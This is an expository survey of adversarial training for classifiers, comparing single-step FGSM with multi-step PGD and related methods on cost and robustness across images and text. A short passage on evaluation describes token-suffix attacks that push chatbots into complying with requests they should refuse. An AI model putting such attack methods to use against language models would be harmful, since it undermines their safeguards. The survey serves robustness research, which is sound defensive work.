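# Multi-step attacks and adversarial weight perturbation in adversarial training: what they cost and what robustness they buy

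## How training-time attacks work and how their cost is counted

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly will often mislabel them after someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see, and a text classifier can reverse its label for a film review when someone replaces one word with a synonym. Adversarial training runs such an attack at every training step. An algorithm alters the inputs to raise the model's loss (the number that measures how wrong its outputs are), and the model then learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels.

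*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made adversarial training practical by building each altered input from a single gradient. Later versions take many gradient steps per input, and some also temporarily disturb the model's weights (adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP). These attacks add computing time because they run inside the training loop, and researchers disagree about how much attack is worth the extra time.

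### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in the form that nearly everyone now uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the formula, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change the attack makes. The attacker's task is the inner problem, which is to find the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. Training addresses the outer problem by adjusting the weights to lower the average loss under these worst-case changes.

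The set $S$ contains the allowed changes to an input. It is usually a ball whose radius $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$, while under the $\ell_2$ norm, the length of the whole change vector may not exceed $\epsilon$. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight of the 255 brightness levels in each colour channel.

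If training could solve the inner problem exactly, a small outer loss would guarantee that no change inside $S$ fools the model on those inputs. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so training uses whatever change the inner attack finds, and the loss there is at most the true maximum. A weak inner attack can therefore leave the training loss low while worse changes remain in $S$.

### One step and several steps

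The gradient of the loss with respect to the input records how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only its signs:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every input value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the strongest possible attack under an $\ell_\infty$ budget if the loss is linear around $x$, and it is exact for logistic regression. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work on them too. The small changes add up across inputs, so if a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no input moves by more than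 $\epsilon$.

The fast gradient method (FGM) keeps the gradient's direction and scales it to a fixed length. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used it in this form, written here with the loss in place of their log-probability:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes $K$ smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient before each one:

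$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)$$

The projection $\Pi$ leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is within the budget and otherwise returns the nearest allowed point. For an $\ell_2$ ball, this means shrinking the vector to length $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ version steps by the gradient's sign and clips each coordinate to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. Implementations often start from a small random $\delta_0$ instead of zero. PGD-7 takes seven of these steps.

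A small made-up case shows what the extra steps can buy. Take an input of two numbers, an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon = 1$, and a loss that near this input equals $1 + \delta_1 + 0.5\,\delta_2 + 2\,\delta_2^2$. At the start the gradient is $(1, 0.5)$. FGM scales it to length 1, lands on $(0.89, 0.45)$ and lifts the loss from 1 to 2.52. PGD with $K = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ goes another way, because the gradient turns as $\delta_2$ grows:

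| Step | Gradient before the step | Change after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.50) | (0.45, 0.22) | 1.66 |
| 2 | (1, 1.39) | (0.74, 0.63) | 2.85 |
| 3 | (1, 3.02) | (0.90, 1.10), projected to (0.63, 0.78) | 3.22 |

The highest loss anywhere within the budget is 3.61, so PGD achieves about 85% of the possible rise and FGM about 58%. Without the squared term, the gradient points the same way everywhere and both attacks finish at the same point, although PGD computes three gradients and FGM computes one. Extra steps help only to the extent that the loss curves within the budget, which depends on the model, the data and the size of $\epsilon$.

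### Text and embeddings

An attacker can change a pixel's value very slightly but can't do the same to a word, because a language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker who stays in the space of real text therefore has to search over substitutions. As Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ candidate replacements for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. Twenty words with ten synonyms each give more than $10^{20}$. Practical attacks use shortcuts, but the search can still take tens of thousands of forward runs of the model for one example, according to Yoo and Qi (2021) in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*.

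Attacks can get around this by changing embeddings instead of words. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand real numbers, which can be changed by any amount. Miyato and colleagues therefore joined the embeddings of a whole text into one long vector and applied FGM to that. Training on perturbed embeddings is much faster than training on actual word substitutions. When Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used text model, on IMDB film reviews, ordinary training took 79 minutes, training with three PGD steps on the embeddings took 158, and training on word substitutions took between 1,494 and 1,601.

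A perturbed embedding usually matches no word, because the vocabulary is a finite set of points in a high-dimensional space and a vector pushed off one of them almost always lands in the empty space between. Miyato and colleagues concluded that their method was no longer a defence against an adversary, since no attacker who types text could produce such an input, and they offered it only as a way to make classifiers generalize better. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is "strictly stronger" than one who can only edit text.

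That second claim may depend on the size of the budget. Swapping one word for another moves the embedding by the full distance between the two words, which may be more than a small budget covers. Altinisik and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.003, and their embedding-trained BERT resisted word substitutions no better than ordinary BERT on IMDB. Averaged over four attacks, 66.2% of attempts succeeded against it, compared with 63.8% against ordinary BERT. With a budget of 0.2, Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, got large gains against word substitutions. The difference in budget is an obvious possible explanation, but the two set-ups differ in other ways too, so it may not be the only one.

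Embedding budgets are also hard to compare between papers. A model can make any fixed perturbation harmless by learning very long embedding vectors. Miyato and colleagues normalized their embeddings to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues did not. Both set one budget for the entire text, whereas *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) gives each token its own budget of 5, 7.5 or 10% of the average embedding length. Some text researchers also use the name PGD for a procedure without the projection, such as the baseline Yang and colleagues describe. Without projection, more steps can also mean a bigger change, so comparing step counts partly means comparing budgets.

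### Counting the cost

Compute is counted here in training passes. Each pass consists of one forward run of the model to compute its output and loss, and one backward run to compute a gradient. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch of examples, and a single-step attack adds a second. PGD-$K$ needs $K+1$ passes, $K$ for the attack and one to update the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give this count for images in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, and Yang and colleagues give it for text. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives the same count for models that predict the effects of a robot's or agent's actions. FGSM needs twice as many passes as ordinary training, two-step PGD three times as many, and three-step PGD four times as many. Perturbing the weights as well normally takes at least one more pass.

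Counting passes makes it easy to compare methods fairly. Yang and colleagues compared ten epochs (full runs through the training data) of PGD-5 with thirty epochs of single-step training, each of which takes 60 passes per example.

Some methods fall outside the formula because they use each backward pass for both the attack and the weight update. Shafahi and colleagues compute the input and weight gradients in the same pass. They repeat each batch several times and reduce the number of epochs to match, so total computation stays at the level of ordinary training. FreeLB, by Zhu and colleagues, averages the weight gradients from its $K$ attack steps, so it needs $K$ passes.

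The count overestimates real training time, partly because an attack step doesn't compute gradients for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that an attack step takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, while an ordinary training pass takes as much as three. On that basis, PGD-$K$ training should take $(2K+3)/3$ times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. The table below compares both predictions with measured ratios from Shafahi and colleagues, Altinisik and colleagues, and *Ignition Phase* (2025), where an ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and a PGD-20 epoch took 123.85.

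| Training run | Attack steps | Cost by passes | Cost by arithmetic | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3× | 2.3× | 2.5× |
| Altinisik and colleagues, BERT on IMDB | 3 | 4× | 3.0× | 2.0× |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8× | 5.7× | 6.9× |
| *Ignition Phase*, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 21× | 14.3× | 6.4× |

The BERT recipe also trains on the clean text and so needs a fifth pass, which makes its row odder than it looks. Fixed overhead probably explains much of the shortfall, because loading data and updating the weights happen once per batch however many attack steps there are. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models the time of an epoch this way, as a constant plus an amount for each step. Its reported times imply roughly 5.5 seconds for the constant and 2.6 seconds for each step, so an attack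 step there took about half as long as an ordinary pass.

Researchers also report cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs, the amount of arithmetic), wall-clock time and peak memory. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed for neural networks in general that such measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. FLOPs do not depend on the machine, but they also do not reflect whether operations can run in parallel. That matters for PGD, whose steps must run one after another because each starts where the last one ended. Wall-clock time reflects this, but it also depends on the hardware and the programmer's skill.

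Wall-clock training time depends partly on the implementers' skill and hardware. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, list PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 at 4,966 minutes as its inventors ran it, and at 69 minutes in their own version, which used a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. A new method's speedup would have looked about seventy times larger against the first figure than against the second. Dehghani and colleagues warn against claims that a fast new method "almost" matches an old one that nobody had tuned for speed.

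Ranking training methods by memory instead of time can reverse their order. PGD can discard the intermediate results of one step before it begins the next, so extra steps take more time but little extra memory. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of image-training methods, plain PGD training took 6,724 seconds and 1.31 gigabytes. ELLE, one of the fast alternatives, reached nearly the same robustness in 2,935 seconds but needed 2.51 gigabytes. For text, *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that embedding perturbations add at most 0.15% to memory use during fine-tuning.

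Savings in time, memory and FLOPs can also differ for large language models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports timings with eight attack steps. On a model of 1.4 billion parameters, perturbing an internal layer took 18% less time per step than perturbing the embeddings and used almost the same memory. A variant that trains a small low-rank add-on saved a further 32% of the time, close to its saving in FLOPs, and more than half the memory. On a model of 3 billion parameters, the same variant saved 74% of the memory but only 13% of the time, much less than its saving in FLOPs, because of overheads such as data movement.

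### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when a specified attack is applied to each input. Papers on text and language models often report the attack success rate instead, which Yoo and Qi define as successful attacks divided by attempts. For a chatbot, an attack succeeds when the attacker gets the output they wanted, such as instructions the model should have refused to give.

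These figures mean little without the name of the attack. Altinisik and colleagues attacked the same ordinary BERT model on IMDB with four word-substitution methods, and the success rate ranged from 46.4% to 80.6%. A model that withstands one attack may still fail against another, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack sets that limit too high.

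Robustness should be tested with a stronger attack than the one used in training, and preferably a different kind, because a model can learn to defeat the training attack without becoming robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows one way this can happen. If a classifier's output scores are very large, its confidence in the right answer rounds to 100% and the gradient of the usual loss is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and finds no adversarial example. Dividing all the scores by a constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it made PGD work again on one published model. Single-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model resists the single-step attack but its accuracy collapses under PGD.

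Croce and Hein's answer, AutoAttack, is now the standard test for images. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, halving it when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot flatten, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, a gradient attack built on different principles from PGD;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

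AutoAttack's developers tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest attack possible. The PGD-trained model in *FastAT Benchmark* shows why using varied attacks matters more than adding steps. Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 lowered its accuracy only from 26.7% to 25.8%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 21.4%.

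Text classifiers have no single agreed test of this sort. Evaluators use several word-substitution attacks, of which TextFooler is perhaps the most common. It finds the words whose removal changes the model's output most and replaces them with words of similar meaning. In the results that Yang and colleagues compare, an ordinary BERT scored 95.0% on clean IMDB reviews and 24.5% under TextFooler. They also count the attack's queries to the model, because a defence that slows attacks has some value even if it eventually fails. Yoo and Qi call a falling success rate for the attack used in training "hardly surprising", so the evidence that matters comes from attacks that were not used to train the model.

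Language models are usually tested with a token-suffix attack, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a request when added to the end of it. A model trained on embedding perturbations is therefore tested against a different kind of attack, which changes whole tokens in a few places instead of shifting every embedding slightly. The theoretical analysis in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) assumes the same mismatch. Training perturbs the embeddings within a ball of radius $\epsilon$, while the test attack alters only the last few worked examples in the prompt.

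*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that grade text, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. The most compute-intensive attack test ran up to 512 rounds of gradient-guided token swaps and took about 24 hours on one H100 GPU for each 3-billion-parameter reward model. The most compute-intensive form of adversarial training for such a model took about nine hours on four H100s, or about 36 GPU-hours.

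## The case that one gradient step is enough

Extra attack steps help only where the loss is curved within the perturbation budget. The case for single-step training is that the loss of real networks curves very little at the budgets people use, so the extra steps of PGD raise it only slightly, while each one requires another forward and backward pass. Switching from PGD-7 to FGSM cuts the passes per batch from eight to two, so a developer can train for four times as many epochs with the same compute, or stop sooner and use less.

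### How linear the loss is

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured linearity directly. They computed the input gradient at an image $x$ and again at a randomly shifted copy $x+\eta$, with each coordinate of $\eta$ drawn uniformly from $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, and took the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

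This gradient alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and is near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. For a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, it was 0.85 before any training on CIFAR-10. During FGSM training with $\epsilon = 8/255$, it was 0.95 until about epoch 23, when catastrophic overfitting occurred. Until then, PGD's extra steps never raised the average loss more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

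Final robustness showed the same pattern. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with several single-step and multi-step methods over a range of budgets, and all the methods did almost equally well up to $6/255$ on CIFAR-10 and $4/255$ on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, $8/255$, is just above that limit, which is one reason researchers have argued about it for so long.

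Newer single-step methods can stay in the linear regime at $8/255$, at least on some data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients before and after the attack step, and shortens later steps when the two disagree. On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its maximum permitted length for almost all of training, which suggests there was little curvature to correct for. The step size kept changing on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, so linearity on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about other kinds of images.

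### Reusing the backward pass

Shafahi and colleagues save passes in another way, by taking the gradients for the weights and for the input from a single backward pass. Their "free" adversarial training treats each batch as follows, starting from a perturbation $\delta$:

1. Run the network forward and backward once on $x+\delta$ and keep both gradients.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
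3. Update the perturbation with the input gradient, by adding $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to $\delta$ and clipping the result to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had $m$ passes, then carry $\delta$ over to the next batch.

Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ offsets the repeats. However, each attack step uses a gradient from slightly outdated weights, and training on the same batch several times in a row lowers clean accuracy when $m$ is large.

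On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$, free training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for PGD-7, but its clean accuracy was about a point lower. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was about three points higher than PGD-7's.

These results don't quite show that one step is enough, because every image still gets $m$ attack steps, with the weights changing between steps. With $m = 2$, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 33.4%. Shafahi and colleagues did show that training can use several attack steps without several extra passes.

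Free training did less well on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. At $\epsilon = 4/255$, a free-trained ResNet-50 kept 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD. A ResNet-50 trained with two-step PGD kept 36.3% but took 3.46 times as long to train. Shafahi and colleagues then free-trained a larger network, ResNet-152, which reached 36.0%. They estimated that it takes about 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50, so it nearly matched the PGD-trained ResNet-50 in less training time.

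Researchers still use the idea. The robust image models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) come from free training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a related shortcut for an interpretability method, keeping one set of perturbations across batches and updating it three times on each batch. The paper calls this efficient "but not principled" because the perturbations could get stuck at a weak local optimum, so its evaluations start from fresh perturbations and take more steps.

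### FGSM with a random start

By 2019 many researchers had written off plain FGSM training. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, described the usual experience, in which models trained against cheap, weak attacks resist those attacks and break down under stronger ones. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training does resist PGD, although each of its attack updates is an FGSM step. They suspected that the starting point made the difference, because free training begins each attack from a leftover perturbation and FGSM begins from zero. Their own method draws a random starting point and takes one step from there:

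$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\right),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\right)$$

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\epsilon = 8/255$, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
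| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by giving the network more varied perturbations, including ones that don't push every pixel to the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel forced to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD, so that kind of variety was not essential.

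Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit of the random start to local linearity. A random start followed by clipping makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At the recommended step of $10/255$, the perturbation is about as long as one that moves every pixel by $7/255$. So they tried plain FGSM with a step of $7/255$ and no randomness, and got 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start. The full step of $8/255$ gave 36.4%, even though they stopped all three runs before any collapse. This supports the local-linearity argument, but it also means that at this budget, increasing the step by one brightness level lowered robust accuracy by 9 percentage points.

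Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, conflict. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on it and used an exact solver to determine, for each image, whether any change within a budget of 0.1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) could fool the network. The FGSM-trained network was provably robust on 96.8% of images and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. Such proof is better evidence than surviving an attack. In *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) used a budget of 0.3 and found that networks trained with one or four steps resisted only the attack they had trained on, while eight steps worked as well as 128. Their one-step attack had a step size of $2.5\epsilon$, which pushes every pixel to the limit wherever it starts, much like the last row of the table. That may explain why one step failed, but it doesn't explain why four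 steps also failed.

### How much of the speed-up came from the single step

In 2020, Wong and colleagues reported training a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, where earlier papers had reported 10 hours for free training and 80 hours for the original PGD training. On ImageNet they needed 12 hours instead of 50. Their own comparison shows that most of the CIFAR-10 gain came from a faster training set-up rather than from the attack. This set-up, labelled "fast recipe" in the table, uses half-precision arithmetic, a smaller network and a learning rate that rises steadily and then falls to zero over a short run.

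| Run, CIFAR-10 to 45% robust accuracy | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free training, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free training, fast recipe | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with random start, fast recipe | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Training in the last row was about 780 times faster than in the first. The recipe and the smaller network account for a factor of 284, and replacing seven attack steps with one accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. An FGSM epoch was about four times as fast as a PGD-7 epoch, as expected from the pass count, but FGSM needed 1.5 times as many epochs to reach the target.

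The 45% target also favours FGSM. With longer training under the same recipe, PGD-7 reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the best FGSM run reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. FGSM was therefore the better choice for 15 minutes of training, but PGD would probably have been better for an hour.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM with free training, which needs only one pass per batch where FGSM needs two. FGSM was still faster because it ran for 15 epochs instead of 92, with smaller images early on and lower precision. Free training got worse when they gave it the same shortcuts, so part of the speedup does depend on FGSM tolerating a short schedule. Robust accuracy was about 43% for both at $\epsilon = 2/255$, and free training was a point ahead at $4/255$. Clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 points lower with FGSM.

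Many published comparisons of fast methods are hard to interpret because their training recipes differ. *FastAT Benchmark* runs more than twenty methods with the same networks and training schedule and no extra data, so that differences in the results come from the methods themselves. Outside image classification, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* reports that two-step and three-step PGD did not consistently beat FGSM with a random start.

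### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

The most favourable recent evidence for a single step comes from fine-tuning, where a developer adapts an existing model to a new dataset. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, started from two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, already adversarially trained on ImageNet at $\epsilon = 4/255$. They fine-tuned these on five datasets with either PGD-7 or FGSM without a random start. In different runs, they trained all the weights, only the final layer, only the bias terms, or small added layers called adapters. The robustness figures are each model's best result during training under ten-step PGD.

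On Caltech256, a set of everyday-object photographs, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole Swin model took 2.26 hours on one A100 GPU. PGD-7 took 13.50 hours and FGSM about 3.9. FGSM lost 0.88 points of robustness at $4/255$ (63.64% against 64.52%) and only 0.11 points at $8/255$ (50.13% against 50.24%). Zhao and Bagchi call the second gap an outlier, and the averages over all four ways of fine-tuning do show larger losses at the larger budget:

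| Dataset (Swin) | FGSM minus PGD-7 at 4/255, points | FGSM minus PGD-7 at 8/255, points | PGD-7, minutes | FGSM, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | −0.35 | −1.04 | 776 | 192 |
| Stanford Dogs | +0.33 | −1.15 | 380 | 94 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.40 | −1.10 | 41 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.85 | −2.08 | 792 | 195 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.67 | −1.60 | 792 | 195 |

Across the five datasets, FGSM lost 0.39 points at $4/255$ and 1.39 at $8/255$, took a quarter of the time, and had slightly higher clean accuracy. For ViT, the average loss at $8/255$ was 1.85 points. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on the dog and flower datasets, where the average gaps were half a point or less at both budgets, though they used only 1,000 images per dataset.

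Starting from a robust model probably helps because its loss is already fairly smooth around its inputs, so a single step is accurate and training has less time to make the loss less smooth. Zhao and Bagchi add that training fewer weights limits how far the model's internal features can move. Their results at larger budgets are consistent with this. At $16/255$ on Caltech256, FGSM trailed PGD by 10.0 points when all the Swin weights were trained and by 3.8 when only the final layer was. By contrast, a network they trained from scratch with FGSM at $8/255$ ended with almost no robustness to PGD, but it was a ResNet-50 and not a transformer, so the starting point was not the only difference.

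The fourfold saving does not count the earlier adversarial training on ImageNet. The study is good evidence that training with one gradient step can transfer existing robustness to a new dataset, but much weaker evidence that it can create robustness from scratch.

For a developer who has a robust starting model, the choice of which parameters to fine-tune may matter more than the number of attack steps. On Stanford Dogs at $8/255$, PGD-7 fine-tuning of the whole Swin model took 397 minutes and reached 24.5% robust accuracy. FGSM fine-tuning of only the bias terms took 98 minutes and reached 35.9%. Using PGD-7 on the bias terms added 1.3 points but took 381 minutes.

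## The case for several steps

Because the inner attack may miss the worst input, the training loss is only a lower bound on the worst loss within the perturbation budget. Supporters of multi-step attacks accept that FGSM needs less compute, but argue that its bound can be too loose for the saving to be worthwhile.

### How loose the bound can be

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with layers ten times wider than the other, separately on unaltered photographs, FGSM inputs and PGD inputs. Both attacks had a budget of $8/255$. The last column gives the average loss on the inputs used for training.

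| Training inputs | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Unaltered | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| FGSM | Narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

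A loss of 0.0115 means that the narrow FGSM-trained network typically gave the right label a probability of about 99%, even on attacked inputs. But PGD with the same budget reduced its test accuracy to zero. The narrow PGD-trained network had a loss about a hundred times higher but was far more robust.

Both FGSM-trained networks also did better on attacked photographs than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which the network overfits to the very restricted set of changes that FGSM produces. FGSM computes these changes from a gradient that depends on the correct label, so their pattern can help the network identify that label.

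This is strong evidence against plain FGSM at this budget, but not against every single-step method, because Wong and colleagues avoided such a failure by using a random start and a suitable step size.

### Why the weight update needs the worst input

A weak attack can also push the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and the attacker can make only two changes. Change A gives a loss of $2-\theta$ and change B gives $1+2\theta$. At $\theta = 1$ the losses are 1 and 3, so B is the worst case and training should lower $\theta$. But if the attack finds only A, training raises $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ to 1.5 lowers the measured loss from 1 to 0.5 but increases the true worst-case loss from 3 to 4.

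Finding the worst change avoids this problem, by a result called Danskin's theorem. Write the worst loss as $\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. If $L$ is continuously differentiable and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

Training can therefore find $\delta^*$, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient step, without working out how $\delta^*$ would change with the weights. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not hold for their networks, because the loss has kinks and the attacks find only approximate maxima. Their evidence for using the theorem anyway is that the loss on PGD inputs fell steadily during training.

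### Whether PGD finds the worst input

PGD follows the local slope, so it could stop at a low peak in the loss and miss a much higher one elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues looked for such peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. From nearly every start, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

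The end points of the PGD runs were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation budget, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height, so it matters little which one PGD reaches.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD is therefore robust to all such attacks. They also thought several restarts per batch were unnecessary during training, since each image gets a new random start every time it appears.

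Their tests mostly agreed with the conjecture. They trained the wide CIFAR-10 network with seven steps, and its accuracy was 50.0% under seven-step PGD, 45.8% under twenty steps and 46.8% under thirty steps with a different loss function. An MNIST network trained with 40 steps at a budget of 0.3 scored 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under 40-step PGD. Raising the attack to 100 steps with 20 restarts lowered its accuracy under attack to 89.3%.

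One of the MNIST results turned out to be wrong, though. Mądry and colleagues had trained the network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. When they tried $\ell_2$ attacks, PGD found hardly any adversarial examples, even with perturbations of length 4.5, which is enough to change what digit a person sees. They first took this for real resistance, but a later version of their paper reports that an attack without gradients fooled the network much more easily. The network's first layer had learned to round pixels to dark or light, which probably kept PGD from getting a useful gradient. So 100,000 consistent runs are good evidence about gradient attacks, but they can't rule out a worse input that gradients don't lead to.

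Because of the early levelling-off, the argument supports using several steps but gives no reason to use hundreds. Bhat and colleagues' MNIST result, in which eight steps worked as well as 128, is consistent with this.

### PGD on word embeddings

For text, PGD works on a matrix $X$ whose rows are the token embeddings. Zhu and colleagues measure the perturbation $\delta$ by its Frobenius norm, which is the $\ell_2$ norm of $\delta$ flattened into one vector, so the steps and the projection are those of $\ell_2$ PGD. The attack starts from a small random $\delta_0$ and takes $K$ steps, and then one more pass at $X+\delta_K$ updates the weights.

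The attack changes only the word-piece embeddings, not the position embeddings. It assumes that the correct label stays correct, which is plausible only while $\delta$ is small. One budget covers the whole text, so the attack is weaker per token in longer texts. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.2 moves each token's embedding by 0.04 in a 25-token text and by 0.02 in a 100-token text.

Some defences for text omit the projection. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, call the resulting methods PGD-K++ and FreeLB++. Each step has length $\alpha$, so the perturbation can grow with every step, up to

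$$\lVert\delta_K\rVert \le \lVert\delta_0\rVert + K\alpha$$

When Li and colleagues kept the projection but set $\epsilon = 1$, they got the same results as with no projection, because the steps were too short to reach the limit.

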